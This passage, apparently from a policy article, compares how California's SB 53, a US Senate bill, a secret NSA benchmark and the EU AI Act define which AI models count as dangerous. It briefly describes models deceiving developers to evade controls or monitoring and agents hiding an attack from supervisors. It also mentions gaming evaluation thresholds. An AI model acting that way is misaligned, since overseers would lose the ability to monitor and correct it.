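SB 53 covers companies based on compute and revenue, and it describes the risks they must consider in terms of specific model abilities. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,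 or evading its developer's control.

It covers deception much more narrowly than the Sanders–Casar bill does. A company must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that hid an attack on another company from their supervisors might qualify, but a chatbot that pretends to be human in a party game would not. The wording is cumbersome, but a company's lawyers could apply it.

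An AI system's abilities are closer than its compute to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and the developer usually does the measuring. A developer that tests less thoroughly will find fewer dangerous abilities. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, from 2025, would have set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy to address this problem. Companies would have had to give the government detailed information about advanced AI before releasing it, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations.

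The Trump administration has adopted a test of ability, though its order still uses the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) set up a voluntary framework for developers. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Secrecy makes it difficult to train a model to the test or to hold its score just below the line. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the benchmark measures anything relevant, and Bean and colleagues found that only about half the articles describing public benchmarks offered evidence that theirs did. Because companies can't run the secret test themselves, those taking part may ask in advance whether a model they are developing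 is likely to qualify.

The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold officials can check. The developer can then argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that is more capable than its size suggests. This works because crossing the threshold only imposes duties, such as testing the model and reporting incidents, which a company can carry out while it contests the classification. A presumption like this would be harder to justify as a basis for criminal punishment such as prison.
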